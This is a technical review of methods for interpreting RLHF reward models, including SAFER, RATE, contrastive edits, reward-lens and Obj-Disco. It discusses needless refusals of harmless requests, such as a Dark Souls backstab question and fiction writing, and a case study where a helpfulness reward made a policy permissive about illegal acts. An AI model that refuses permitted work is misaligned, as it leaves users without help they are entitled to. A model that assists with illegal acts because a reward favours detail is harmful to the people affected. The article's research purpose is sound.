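SAFER treats a feature as a sign of safety if it is more active in chosen responses and as a sign of danger if it is more active in rejected ones. This rule fails when annotators reject a response for being too cautious. SAFER counts feature 11702 as a sign of danger, yet both GPT-4o and a human annotator described it as responding to text about avoiding harm. In one of the feature's example pairs, the user asks how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The chosen response explains the move, and the rejected one refuses because it isn't a safe activity to encourage. The feature may well represent needless caution, but SAFER subtracts its activations as if they indicated unsafe content.

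The top-ranked feature, 1472, has the opposite mismatch. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its score is +0.59, so it is considerably more active in the chosen responses. Perhaps it responds to any discussion of such material, including refusals to produce it. The agreement between people and GPT-4o doesn't resolve this mismatch, since both rated only whether a feature concerned safety, not whether it represented safe or unsafe content.

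Such errors could affect a policy if a developer uses SAFER to clean data. In one pair with a negative score, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The chosen response gives writing advice, and the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning. The annotators were right, and the pair teaches the reward model not to penalise harmless requests. If many of the pairs that SAFER removes are like this one, a policy trained on the cleaned data could refuse more often, and the combined safety score might not reveal the change.

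The formula for s also fails to adjust for length. Suppose the chosen responses contain twice as many sentences as the rejected ones. A feature with average activity that appears at the same rate in both would have totals of, say, 200 and 100. C would be 300, and the feature would score 0.17 even though it has nothing to do with preferences. GPT-4o's ratings should remove features unrelated to safety, but length could still affect the ranking, and even the sign, of those that remain.

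Finally, SAFER's scores measure how features differ between chosen and rejected responses, not how much each feature adds to the reward. The next section covers projecting features onto the reward head, which addresses that more directly. In a small test they call preliminary, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of feature 3389, which responds to refusals and appeals for peace, by five while the reward model scored responses. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 points across 20 safety pairs and 0.02 across 20 chat pairs. For a single pair, they also report that the rejected response's score didn't change. The near-zero effect on chat mostly shows that the feature was inactive there. The rise on safety pairs is more informative than it would be in SARM, because the feature's effect had to pass through several more layers and could have raised or lowered the scores.

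*SteerRM* (2026) describes a similar intervention on formatting. The researchers create pairs of responses that differ in surface format or style, use them to find format-related features in an existing reward model, and suppress those features during scoring. The label "formatting" is better supported than most feature labels because the researchers deliberately made the pairs differ in that respect, whereas SAFER's pairs differ in many ways at once.

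Shi and colleagues retrained many reward models but no policies. Their results therefore show how preference data affect the way a reward model scores safety, but not whether a policy trained on those scores would become more or less safe.

### Explaining a response by examples

One can also explain behaviour through preference data without naming any features. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from a trained policy's bad response and look for the preference pairs that led the reward model to score it highly.

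They use the reward model's last-layer embedding, φ. For each training pair, subtracting the loser's embedding from the winner's gives a direction that the reward model learned to reward. The method searches for pairs whose directions combine to match the embedding of the bad response:

φ(x, y) = Σᵢ ωᵢ [ φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ]

The weights ωᵢ can't be negative and must add up to 1. Because the reward head is linear, the response's reward is the same weighted average of the winners' leads. If three pairs have leads of 3, 2 and 1 points and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reward is 2.3. If no combination matches the embedding exactly, the method explains the nearest point a combination can reach. Finding the best set of pairs would take too long, so the algorithm adds the closest pairs one at a time until a match exists.

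This avoids wrong labels, but someone still has to read the pairs and work out what they have in common. That could be hard, because an exact match in a space with thousands of dimensions may need thousands of pairs. The equation also sets the reward of one response equal to an average of differences, although the absolute level of a reward is arbitrary. Explaining the gap between the bad response and a better one would avoid this problem.

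Liu and colleagues did train policies. They reversed the reward model's training on the pairs they had identified, then trained the policy further on the prompts where it had given bad responses, with a penalty for changing its behaviour on the others. In dialogue and summarisation tests with models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, judged by GPT-4, this raised the policies' win rates over the starting model by 4 to 13 percentage points. On the prompts where the old policy had given bad responses, GPT-4 rated the new policy's answers as better 73% to 81% of the time.

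The researchers regard those last figures as evidence that the explanations are correct. But part of the improvement could have come from the extra training, since the old policy had no second round on the prompts it got wrong. Reversing the training on an equal number of randomly chosen pairs, then adding the same extra round, would show how much of the improvement depended on which pairs were reversed. Even if the explanations are correct, the method explains only individual responses. To explain a trait, such as long answers, a developer could run it on many long responses and check whether the winners in the resulting pairs are also unusually long.

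### When "good reasoning" means a finished answer

Both SAFER and the method for picking SARM's safety feature identify features that differ between higher- and lower-rated responses. But these responses may differ in more than the quality of interest. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues found a clear case of this in mathematical and other step-by-step reasoning (*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, August 2026).

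The researchers took answers that a policy had written during GRPO training and kept 1,000 with high rewards and 1,000 with low ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for these answers. It gives each feature its own activation threshold instead of keeping a fixed number active. Using all the features, the two groups did not separate, with a silhouette score of 0.005 (1 is perfect separation and 0 is none). The researchers then kept only the features that best distinguished the groups and projected them into a few dimensions, which raised the score to 0.79.

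Nagilla and colleagues conclude that these features mostly capture whether an answer is complete, so it would be misleading to label them "good reasoning". In their data, 99% of the high-reward answers put a final result in the required box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward answers were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A classifier that saw only an answer's length, whether it had a boxed result and whether it had properly closed its reasoning section ranked a random high-reward answer above a random low-reward one 70% of the time. One that counted words and phrases did so 83% of the time in cross-validation and 75% on a separate held-out set. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text barely separated high-reward from low-reward answers using the same activations, even after a similar selection of features. Nagilla and colleagues attribute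 the 0.79 to fitting and selecting features on the same data.

The evidence for completeness in particular is somewhat weaker than that conclusion suggests. The 70% figure varied a lot between test splits. The word-counting classifier also did about as well after the researchers removed the words that mark a final answer, so other differences in vocabulary must matter too. Each experiment was also run only once. Still, the results are enough to show that a feature shouldn't be called "reasoning" just because it separates high-reward from low-reward answers.

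Completeness may also be a good explanation of the reward, since an answer that stops halfway deserves a low score. But mistaking "finished answer" for "good reasoning" would lead us to predict that training will improve the steps of an argument, when we should expect the policy to stop breaking off early and to put more results in boxes. Repeating the analysis using only complete answers of similar length could separate the two explanations by showing which features still distinguish the answers with high rewards.

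## Testing explanations by intervention: RATE, contrastive edits and reward-lens

Responses with high and low rewards differ in many ways at once, so comparing finished answers does not show which difference caused the scores. An experimenter can test whether an explanation identifies the cause by changing one thing, either in the text of a response or in the reward model's activations, and then scoring the response again.

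### Rewriting a response twice

Suppose we want to know how much a reward model rewards an attribute W, such as positive sentiment, which a response either has (W = 1) or lacks (W = 0). Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, define the answer as an average treatment effect:

ATE = E[ R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0)) ]

Here R is the reward, and y(1) and y(0) are two versions of the same response that differ only in W. A dataset normally contains just one of them. Comparing the average rewards of positive and negative responses is a poor substitute, because if the negative ones also contain more typos, the difference in averages includes the effect of those typos.

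A language model can write the missing version if told to change only the sentiment, but it tends to change other things too. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, which nearly always corrects typos whatever the instructions. Comparing the scores of an original and its rewrite therefore measures the effect of these extra changes as well as the effect of the attribute. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) has GPT-4o reverse the attribute and then reverse it back. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the score of the original. Both rewrites contain GPT-4o's corrections, so the effect of the corrections should cancel out.

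To test this, the researchers took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. They scored the reviews with FsfairX, the reward model on which ArmoRM is built. Starting with a vowel should have no effect on the score. The paper prints these scores for two reviews:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, typos in 30% of words | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
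| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

If we had only these two reviews, comparing the originals would give vowels an effect of −2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 and 0, for an average of −1.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, for an average of −0.05, which is close to the right answer. To make the second review start with a vowel, GPT-4o turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite kept the "ex-", so this change also shouldn't affect the comparison between rewrites.

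Write a(W) for the part of the score that depends on the attribute and e for the part that depends on whatever GPT-4o changes by accident. For a response that starts with the attribute, the two comparisons are

original − first rewrite = a(1) − a(0) + e(original) − e(first)

second rewrite − first rewrite = a(1) − a(0) + e(second) − e(first)

The two e terms in the second line cancel on average under two assumptions. GPT-4o's accidental changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, so that the model fixes typos as often when making a review positive as when making it negative. The effect of those changes must also simply add to the effect of everything else. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under these assumptions.

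In the full experiment, the other two methods gave increasingly negative estimates as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. RATE's estimate of the effect of length on a sentiment classifier also stayed near zero, even when the researchers made nearly all the long reviews positive. An estimator that always returned zero would pass both tests. In a third test, on how helpfulness affects ArmoRM's score, RATE's estimate was positive and stayed almost constant as the researchers made helpful answers increasingly complex on average. The estimate is therefore stable, though the true size of the effect is unknown.

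### How much of length bias is real

On several leading reward models, RATE gave much smaller estimates than a simple comparison of averages for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger estimates for the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of measurement. The company NCSOFT built one of the models to try to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. RATE's estimates suggest that the correction achieved less than it seems to have, and may have introduced a penalty on complexity.

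The paper's appendix includes ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit. Being long adds an average of 0.019 points if we compare the originals with their first rewrites, but only 0.002 if we compare the two rewrites. One original had no capital letters at the start of its sentences, and GPT-4o fixed this while making the answer longer. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how the effect of tidying an answer can be mistaken for an effect of length.

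Lengthening an answer always changes something else too, because the extra words have to contain something. GPT-4o probably adds explanation when it lengthens an answer and removes it when it shortens one, so results from its rewrites don't show that reward models are indifferent to length. Fein and colleagues instead padded correct maths answers, and found effects of length in all five reward models they tested. Both results can be right, since explaining more and padding are different edits.

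In another example from the same appendix, a user mentioned "task rabbit", and the original response, labelled as negative in sentiment, asked what that meant. When told to make the response positive, GPT-4o instead explained what Task Rabbit is. ArmoRM's score rose from 0.077 to 0.108, then fell to 0.094 when GPT-4o rewrote the explanation to be negative. RATE is right not to count the whole initial rise as an effect of sentiment, since the first rewrite also turned a question into an explanation. But the difference of 0.014 between the two explanations shows the effect of sentiment only in explanations, and it applies to clarifying questions only if ArmoRM treats sentiment the same way in both.

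### Edits that reverse a preference

RATE measures an average over many responses. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses edits to explain a single choice between two responses. It lists fifteen attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response and then rewrites the response around them, making the preferred response worse and the rejected response better.

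Suppose a student asks for advice about an exam, and the reward model scores one response 2.0 and another 1.2. A vaguer version of the first response scores 1.5, so it still wins. A version that encourages cheating scores 0.8, so the preference reverses. In this example, harmlessness mattered more to the choice than helpfulness did. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons that its edits reverse. The researchers use this rate to rank the fifteen attributes for each reward model.

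The researchers compared three small OpenAssistant reward models, two built on DeBERTa (v1 and v2) and one on Pythia. On two general helpfulness datasets, the models' rankings were fairly similar, with Kendall correlations between 0.47 and 0.79 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). On a harmlessness dataset, when GPT-4o edited the preferred responses, the correlation between v1's and Pythia's rankings was still 0.68, but v2's ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with v1's and 0.10 with Pythia's. The edits that most often reversed v2's preferences concerned harmfulness, evasiveness, sensitive information and neutrality. Only v2 had been trained on that dataset, so the researchers had good reason to expect the difference that the method found.

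Contrastive edits can also distinguish models that make the same choice. Both v1 and v2 preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number. Five edits, each on a different attribute, such as appropriateness or relevance, reversed v1's choice. Of the five edits that lowered v2's score most, only those on sensitivity and informativeness reversed its choice. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2's preference has the more trustworthy basis.

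The edits are less specific than their labels. GPT-4o was instructed to make the response worse than its competitor overall, as well as on the named attribute, so an edit labelled "complexity" might also add a mistake. The method also rewrites only once, so GPT-4o's habits don't cancel out. Flip rates also depend on the original gap between the two scores, because an edit that lowers the score by one point reverses a lead of 0.5 but not a lead of 2. Within one model, the leads are the same for all fifteen attributes, so their ranking may still hold, but flip rates are hard to compare between models.

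The rankings also depend on whether GPT-4o edits the preferred or the rejected response. Within each model, the correlation between the ranking from worsening preferred responses and the ranking from improving rejected ones was between 0.03 and 0.49. A fixed weight for each attribute can't easily represent this difference. Reber and colleagues similarly estimate separate effects for responses that have an attribute and responses that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially.

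The clearest result comes from a very small edit. While making responses less appropriate, GPT-4o often inserted "the hell" into replies such as "What do you mean?". The researchers collected 110 of these pairs and counted how often each reward model preferred the rude version, adding two larger models that ranked well on RewardBench:

| Reward model | Preferred the rude version |
|---|---|
| Pythia (1.4B) | 75% |
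| DeBERTa v1 (0.4B) | 51% |
| DeBERTa v2 (0.4B) | 56% |
| NCSOFT's OffsetBias (8B) | 30% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 15% |

Even the best of these models scored the rude version higher about one time in seven. The edits centre on one short phrase, so what changed is much clearer than with an attribute like complexity.

### Splitting a score across layers

These methods need only the reward model's scores. *reward-lens*, a software library with a single-author preprint from April 2026, looks inside the model instead. In a transformer, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. At the last token, the final total is

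h = h_embed + Σₗ ( attnₗ + mlpₗ )

where h_embed is the token's initial representation and l numbers the layers. The reward head is linear, so r = w · h + b. Substituting the sum for h gives

r = w · h_embed + Σₗ ( w · attnₗ + w · mlpₗ ) + b

A model with 32 layers therefore has 64 components, each with its own number of points. These models normalise h before passing it to the reward head, but the library leaves this step out of its projections. As a result, the contributions add up exactly to w · h + b but not necessarily to the score the model outputs.

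Features from a sparse autoencoder allow a similar split. If the autoencoder approximates h as a sum of features, with strengths fᵢ and directions dᵢ, then

r ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ ( w · dᵢ ) + constant

The product w · dᵢ works like a feature's weight in SARM. The sum is approximate because the autoencoder never reconstructs h perfectly, and it applies only to the activation that the reward head reads. SAFER's features come from three-quarters of the way up the network, so projecting them onto the reward head would miss what the later layers do with them. The preprint proposes measuring how much of the reward a few features can account for, but reports no results.

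The library can also add a direction to the activation and record how the score changes. It finds directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, by averaging the differences between paired examples. In Skywork, the score rose linearly with the amount of each direction added, which the preprint treats as evidence that the model represents concepts linearly. By default, though, the library takes these directions from the final layer, next to the linear reward head, where the algebra already implies a nearly linear change. Each slope is about 2.8 to 3.0 times the direction's alignment with w, so the experiment adds little information beyond the alignment figures.

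The directions also may not represent the qualities they are named for. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet adding either direction raises Skywork's score by a similar amount (0.77 and 0.71 points per unit). In the library's test of confidence by editing the text, Skywork scored the confident versions lower, although that test used only two pairs. Perhaps the two directions share some other quality that Skywork rewards.

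### Swapping activations between responses

Activation patching tests whether the reward model's preference depends on a particular component. The experimenter runs the model on the preferred and rejected responses and saves the activations, then reruns it on the preferred response with one component's output replaced by its output for the rejected response. If the score falls sharply, the preference depended on that component. *reward-lens* calls this noising. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the choice of the second input essentially defines the task. Two responses from RewardBench differ in many ways, so patching between them can't isolate, for example, the components that handle correctness.

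*reward-lens* ranks the 64 components by the size of their contributions and by the size of their patching effects, then measures the Spearman correlation between the rankings:

| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

These correlations would be strongly positive if the components with larger contributions also tended to have larger causal effects. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions, of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs, at 30.31 and 11.53 points, and the first attention block, at 6.09 points.

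The preprint's abstract reports the two means alongside a total of about 695 preference pairs per model, but the correlations come from only three pairs per model, the first in each category. The preprint acknowledges this limitation. It uses the other pairs for other analyses, such as counting which components made large contributions. Patching every component takes about half an hour per pair on one high-end graphics processor, so all 695 pairs would take about two weeks, but 50 would take about a day.

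### Why contributions and causes can differ

Some disagreement should be expected. Suppose component A detects that a response is a refusal but adds nothing to the reward directly. Component B reads A's output and adds 5 points. Component C also reads A's output, but adds 4 points only when B adds nothing.

| Component | Contribution | Fall in score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
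| C | 0 | 0 |

B makes the only contribution, but removing it lowers the score by just 1 point because C takes over. Removing A lowers the score by all 5 points because both B and C depend on it. C's response to B's absence is nonlinear, and a sum of contributions from a single run can't reveal it. The preprint gives a similar explanation for its results, which is that later components can compensate for a missing late MLP, but nothing can replace the information that early layers supply.

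Compensation by later components can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalisation step and the reward head follow it. Replacing its output with the one from the rejected response's last token should change w · h by exactly the difference between its two contributions, which appears to be the 5.60 points in the helpfulness pair. Yet the preprint reports near-zero patching effects for the late MLPs with the largest contributions.

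The likely cause is how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the preferred response's last token keeps its original activation. The reward head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP has no effect in that case. (If 5.60 is instead the contribution to the preferred response alone, the comparison is between a total and a difference, which could also produce a mismatch.) Some of the negative correlation may therefore come from misaligned tokens rather than redundancy.

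The 30-point effect also looks suspicious. Skywork's scores for helpfulness pairs differ by 6.4 points on average, so this patch probably pushed the score far below that of either response. Copying activations by position at the first MLP mixes information about the words of two different texts, which may produce activations that never occur normally. The library includes a check for such activations, but the preprint doesn't report the check's results for these pairs.

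Another problem with ArmoRM's figures is that the library defaults to the plain average of the nineteen heads instead of the gated reward, and the preprint defines both contributions and patching effects using the direction of that average. The average gives verbosity the same positive weight as every other attribute, whereas ArmoRM's correction is meant to penalise it. The mean of −0.027 therefore concerns a different reward from the one ArmoRM outputs.

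Three pairs and a questionable patching method are too little evidence to show how badly contributions predict causes in reward models. The general warning that contributions can be a poor guide to causes still holds, and the advice on *reward-lens*'s package page to explore with contributions and then check important claims by patching is sensible. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a related problem in a model that controls robots. A gradient-based estimate of patching effects, which takes less compute than patching, had a correlation of only 0.097 with the actual effects, and this was not statistically significant. The size of the problem varied between models.

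Internal edits can also repair a reward model. Fein and colleagues measured biases in responses, then changed the model's internal processing to reduce them. They report that this reduced the targeted biases without making the rewards less accurate, though they propose it only for simple biases that come from spurious correlations. Because they measured the biases beforehand, they could check whether the edit had reduced them.

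### When the reward model isn't the cause

Each of these experiments changes either the text given to a reward model or the model itself, then measures how the score changes. At best, the result shows what causes the score on responses like those in the test. None of the experiments trains a policy, and even a perfect measurement of the reward model's sensitivities would not be enough to predict what a policy learns.

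Suppose a reward model scores only correctness, and a policy's long answers are correct more often than its short ones. A perfect version of RATE would correctly estimate that length has no effect on the reward. But training would still make long answers more common, just as rewarding helpfulness raised verbosity in the Gaussian example.

The policy therefore responds to the simple difference in averages that RATE is designed to correct, so a correlation that would mislead someone studying the reward model partly drives the policy. A reward model's preference can also have little effect on the policy. For example, a policy that almost never writes "the hell" would get few chances to learn from Pythia's preference for it.

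RATE can still help find where a trait came from. If a policy's answers get longer and length has no causal effect on the reward, the developer should look at what else distinguishes the policy's long answers. The conference summary of *RATE* similarly suggests using it to narrow down whether the reward model or another part of training caused a problem. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how a reward model's causal sensitivities affect a policy trained on it.

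The *reward-lens* preprint proposes, as future work, an experiment to test a prediction about a policy. A developer would leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the library to predict which quality a policy will neglect, and then train a policy with PPO to see whether that quality gets worse.

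## Recovering objectives from a policy's training path: Obj-Disco

Obj-Disco takes a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, compares its answers at successive points in training, and searches for a short list of plain-language objectives that would account for the rewards those answers received. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) then train a new policy on the recovered objectives and compare it with the original. Neither RATE nor *reward-lens* includes this step.

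Unlike HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM, Obj-Disco doesn't require anyone to name the objectives beforehand. Chen and colleagues designed it to find traits that a developer wouldn't have thought to look for.

### Searching for what the current list misses

The developer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. In the GRPO runs with public reward models, for example, Chen and colleagues used the checkpoints from steps 0, 125, 250, 375 and 500. Each checkpoint answers the same prompts, and the original reward model scores the answers. Every prompt then has a trajectory of responses and rewards.

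An objective is a short phrase, such as "increase response length and verbosity". To turn it into a number, GPT-4o-mini scores each response from 1 to 10, using a rubric and sample answers that a language model can write for any new objective. Treating these scores as numbers between 0 and 1, a linear regression predicts the reward:

r(x, y) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ(x, y)

Here sᵢ is the response's score on objective i. The weights can't be negative, because the method looks for objectives whose scores rise during training. If politeness falls, the objective has to be something like "become less polite". The prediction error, which Chen and colleagues call Obj-Error, is the root mean square of the gap between actual and predicted rewards:

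Obj-Error = √( average of [ r(x, y) − Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ(x, y) ]² )

The search adds one objective at a time and never revisits earlier choices. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random and keep the 25 whose rewards the current list predicts worst, averaged over the checkpoints.
2. Show GPT-4o-mini the trajectories for three of these prompts at a time, along with the objectives found so far, and have it propose two new ones.
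3. Try each candidate in the regression. Fit the weights on every checkpoint except the last, and keep the candidate that gives the smallest error on the last one.
4. Check that the candidate is interpretable and follows a trend. If it fails, discard it and start the next round.

The search ends when the list reaches a length that the user has chosen.

Suppose the only objective so far is "more detail", and three checkpoints answer a question about picking a lock. Their answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, but the rewards predicted from level of detail are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, for a mean squared error of 0.03. On a question about gardening, the rewards are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and the predictions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, for an error of 0.003. Because the lock question has the larger error, Obj-Disco shows it to GPT-4o-mini, which may identify that the policy has stopped refusing.

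A prompt can also have a large error for a reason that has no effect on training. If a reward model scores every answer to a medical question two points lower than answers to other questions, the regression will predict all of those scores badly. Obj-Error compares raw scores, so the search could use one of its few objectives to explain differences between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average from its rewards and objective scores before the regression would prevent this.

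### Two lenient checks

The interpretability check is meant to establish that people would score responses on an objective the way the method does. In practice, Chen and colleagues compare GPT-4o-mini's scores with the average of scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, and accept a mean difference of up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because GPT-4o-mini is on both sides of the comparison, if it gives the same score each time, an objective can pass even when the two models differ by 0.3 on average.

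A separate human study gives a better idea of how interpretable the objectives are. Fifteen participants made 400 judgements in total, scoring responses using the same descriptions, rubrics and examples. Their scores correlated with the model's at 0.50. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for improvement.

For the trend check, Obj-Disco fits a straight line and three kinds of curve to an objective's average score at earlier checkpoints, then tests how well each predicts the score at the next one. The check allows a mean squared error of up to 0.12, equivalent to missing by about 0.35. An average over many responses will rarely move that far between checkpoints, so an objective whose score hardly changed could pass. These checks can catch a badly garbled objective, but most of the evidence for any objective on the final list comes from the regression.

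### Training on the recovered list

Chen and colleagues measure success by training a fresh policy with the recovered objectives and weights as its reward. They then calculate

Model-Fit = (average original reward of the policy trained on the recovered objectives) / (average original reward of the policy trained on the original reward)

The original reward model scores both policies, so the new policy can't do well merely by getting high scores from the judge that scores the recovered objectives. A value of 1 means the two policies earn the same original reward.

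In the controlled experiments, the researchers built the original reward as an equally weighted sum of three judged objectives. For summaries of Reddit posts, these were thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language. For dialogue, ethical behaviour replaced family-friendly language. The researchers trained policies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, using both PPO and GRPO. Other experiments used a public DeBERTa reward model, a 3-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and a reward model the researchers had trained to prefer friendly, witty answers.

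Two simpler methods served as baselines for Obj-Disco. Zero-Shot shows a language model a random sample of trajectories and has it write the whole list of objectives at once. Iter-Filter generates many candidates, picks among them at random and drops those that fail the two checks. Only Obj-Disco consistently exceeded a Model-Fit of 90%. Zero-Shot sometimes came close, but its results varied more between runs.

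Using the whole trajectory also seems to help. In a controlled dialogue experiment, a version that used only the first and last checkpoints often had a lower Model-Fit. Replacing the linear regression with gradient boosting or a small neural network made little difference, so Chen and colleagues kept the linear regression, whose weights people can read.

### What a Model-Fit of 90% can hide

The lay summary of *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* on the ICML website states that the objectives "captured over 90% of what the original scoring system was incentivizing". Model-Fit doesn't measure that, because it gives the recovered objectives credit for reward that the policy was already earning before training. If the untrained model earns a share s of the final reward, the share of the gain that the recovered objectives reproduce is

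(Model-Fit − s) / (1 − s)

With Model-Fit at 90%, the result depends heavily on s:

| Untrained model's share of the final reward | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues plot Model-Fit at successive checkpoints, but they don't give the untrained model's value in the text or tables, and they don't subtract it in their 90% claim. That value could be high in the controlled summarisation runs, since an untrained Llama model probably already writes fairly clear, family-friendly summaries.

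The ratio has another problem with an ordinary reward model, whose scores have no natural zero. Suppose the original policy averages 2 points, the new one 1 point and the untrained model 0. Model-Fit is 50%. Adding 8 to every score changes none of the reward model's preferences, but Model-Fit becomes 9/10, or 90%. The new policy's share of the gain over the untrained model is 50% in both cases, so it would be the better figure to report. If the averages are negative, a worse policy can get a higher Model-Fit. For example, if the original policy averages −1 and the new one −2, Model-Fit is 200%.

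Two policies can also earn the same reward while behaving differently. In the summarisation experiment, a policy that scores 0.9 on thoroughness, 0.6 on clarity and 0.9 on family-friendliness earns 0.8, and so does one that scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. Model-Fit would be 100%, even though one policy writes thorough but muddled summaries and the other writes clear ones that leave things out. The researchers could have compared the two policies on each objective in the controlled experiments, where they knew the right objectives.

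Model-Fit can also exceed 1, and Chen and colleagues chose not to penalise this because it suggests that the recovered objectives are a strong proxy for the original reward. That choice is reasonable if the goal is to earn reward, but less so if the goal is to explain what the first policy learned, because a second policy that earns 20% more has presumably learned something else.

Finally, many sensible lists of objectives might do well. Training a policy to "be clear, accurate and detailed" would probably raise its score under most reward models, even if no one had looked at a trajectory. Zero-Shot sometimes nearly ties with Obj-Disco, which suggests that this matters. Training a policy on a generic list written without seeing any responses would show how much of the 90% requires discovery.

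### A helpfulness reward and illegal acts

The most interesting use of Obj-Disco is a case study in which the reward favoured something its makers probably didn't want. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on a public helpfulness reward model built on GPT-2 Large, using prompts from the part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset meant for training harmlessness. Rewarding only helpfulness on such prompts could easily encourage a policy to help with things it should refuse.

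These are the objectives and weights that four of the runs recovered:

| Run | Recovered objectives |
|---|---|
| 1 | Specific, clear practical advice (.35); permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (.08); length and verbosity (.27) |
| 2 | Informativeness and detail (.71); giving explicit personal or sensitive details (.11) |
| 3 | Informativeness and depth of detail (.33); less explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities (.03); biased and prejudiced language (.10) |
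| 4 | Specificity and detail (.78); repetition and verbosity in refusals or disclaimers (.03); filtering of unsafe content (.00) |

In the first run, permissiveness has by far the smallest weight, but the policy could still become permissive, mainly because of the other two objectives. Suppose someone asks for help with shoplifting, and an answer that complies scores 0.5 higher than a refusal on specificity, 0.4 higher on verbosity and 1 higher on permissiveness. After weighting, the compliant answer leads by 0.175 + 0.108 + 0.08 = 0.363. If the permissiveness weight were zero, it would still lead by 0.283, because explaining how to shoplift takes more words and more detail than declining. Rewarding helpfulness raised verbosity in the same way in the Gaussian example.

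To see how reliably each method finds a problem, the researchers ran it 34 times and had GPT-4.1-mini flag objectives that clearly promoted something harmful, such as illegal activity, misinformation or discrimination:

| Method | Runs with a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
| Choosing from a fixed list of 15 | 44.1% |
| Obj-Disco with random prompts instead of poorly predicted ones | 32.4% |
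| Choosing from a fixed list of 3 | 23.5% |
| Iter-Filter | 20.6% |
| Zero-Shot with a small sample | 5.9% |
| Zero-Shot | 0% |

Zero-Shot failed here even though it sometimes did well on Model-Fit. In the printed run, it recovered factual accuracy and informative detail (.59) along with coherence and relevance (.16). A policy trained on those objectives might earn high reward, but a developer reading them would have no warning about illegal acts. Choosing prompts that the current list predicts badly seems to help, although the advantage over random prompts isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.051).

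The advantage over the fixed list of 15 is five runs out of 34, which could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The paper calls that list manually curated, but according to its appendix, the researchers proposed objectives from small batches of prompts and kept those that passed the two checks. The list therefore seems to include what someone had already noticed in the policy's responses, such as casual treatment of unethical behaviour. Comparison with a list of a developer's worries, written before training, would be a fairer test of whether open-ended discovery finds things that people miss.

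GPT-4.1-mini judged only the wording of each objective, so the 58.8% is the rate at which Obj-Disco produced an alarming phrase. Chen and colleagues read samples from the final checkpoint to confirm that the misaligned behaviours were present, but they don't report how common they were. An auditor would want to know how often the policy gives illegal advice before and after training, which is simple to count once Obj-Disco has identified such advice as a possible objective.

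### Different lists from the same training

All four runs in the table found that the reward favours detail, but they agree much less about safety. The first run found that the policy became more permissive about illegal acts, while the third found that it endorsed them less. A policy could do both by discussing crimes freely without recommending them, but a developer who saw only one of these lists would get a very different impression from one who saw only the other. In another run, an objective about describing illegal activities in detail received a weight of .52, compared with .08 for permissiveness in the first run.

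This variation is partly due to the language model that proposes the objectives, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but it also arises because many descriptions can fit the same rewards. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue that methods for inferring a reward from behaviour often return a single, overconfident estimate when the behaviour fits several. Obj-Disco's task is easier because it is given the reward scores, but it still has to divide them among overlapping qualities. Running it many times and reporting how often each kind of objective appears would be more informative than presenting one list. If each run has a 58.8% chance of detecting the problem and the runs are independent, all five of a set of five would miss it about 1% of the time.

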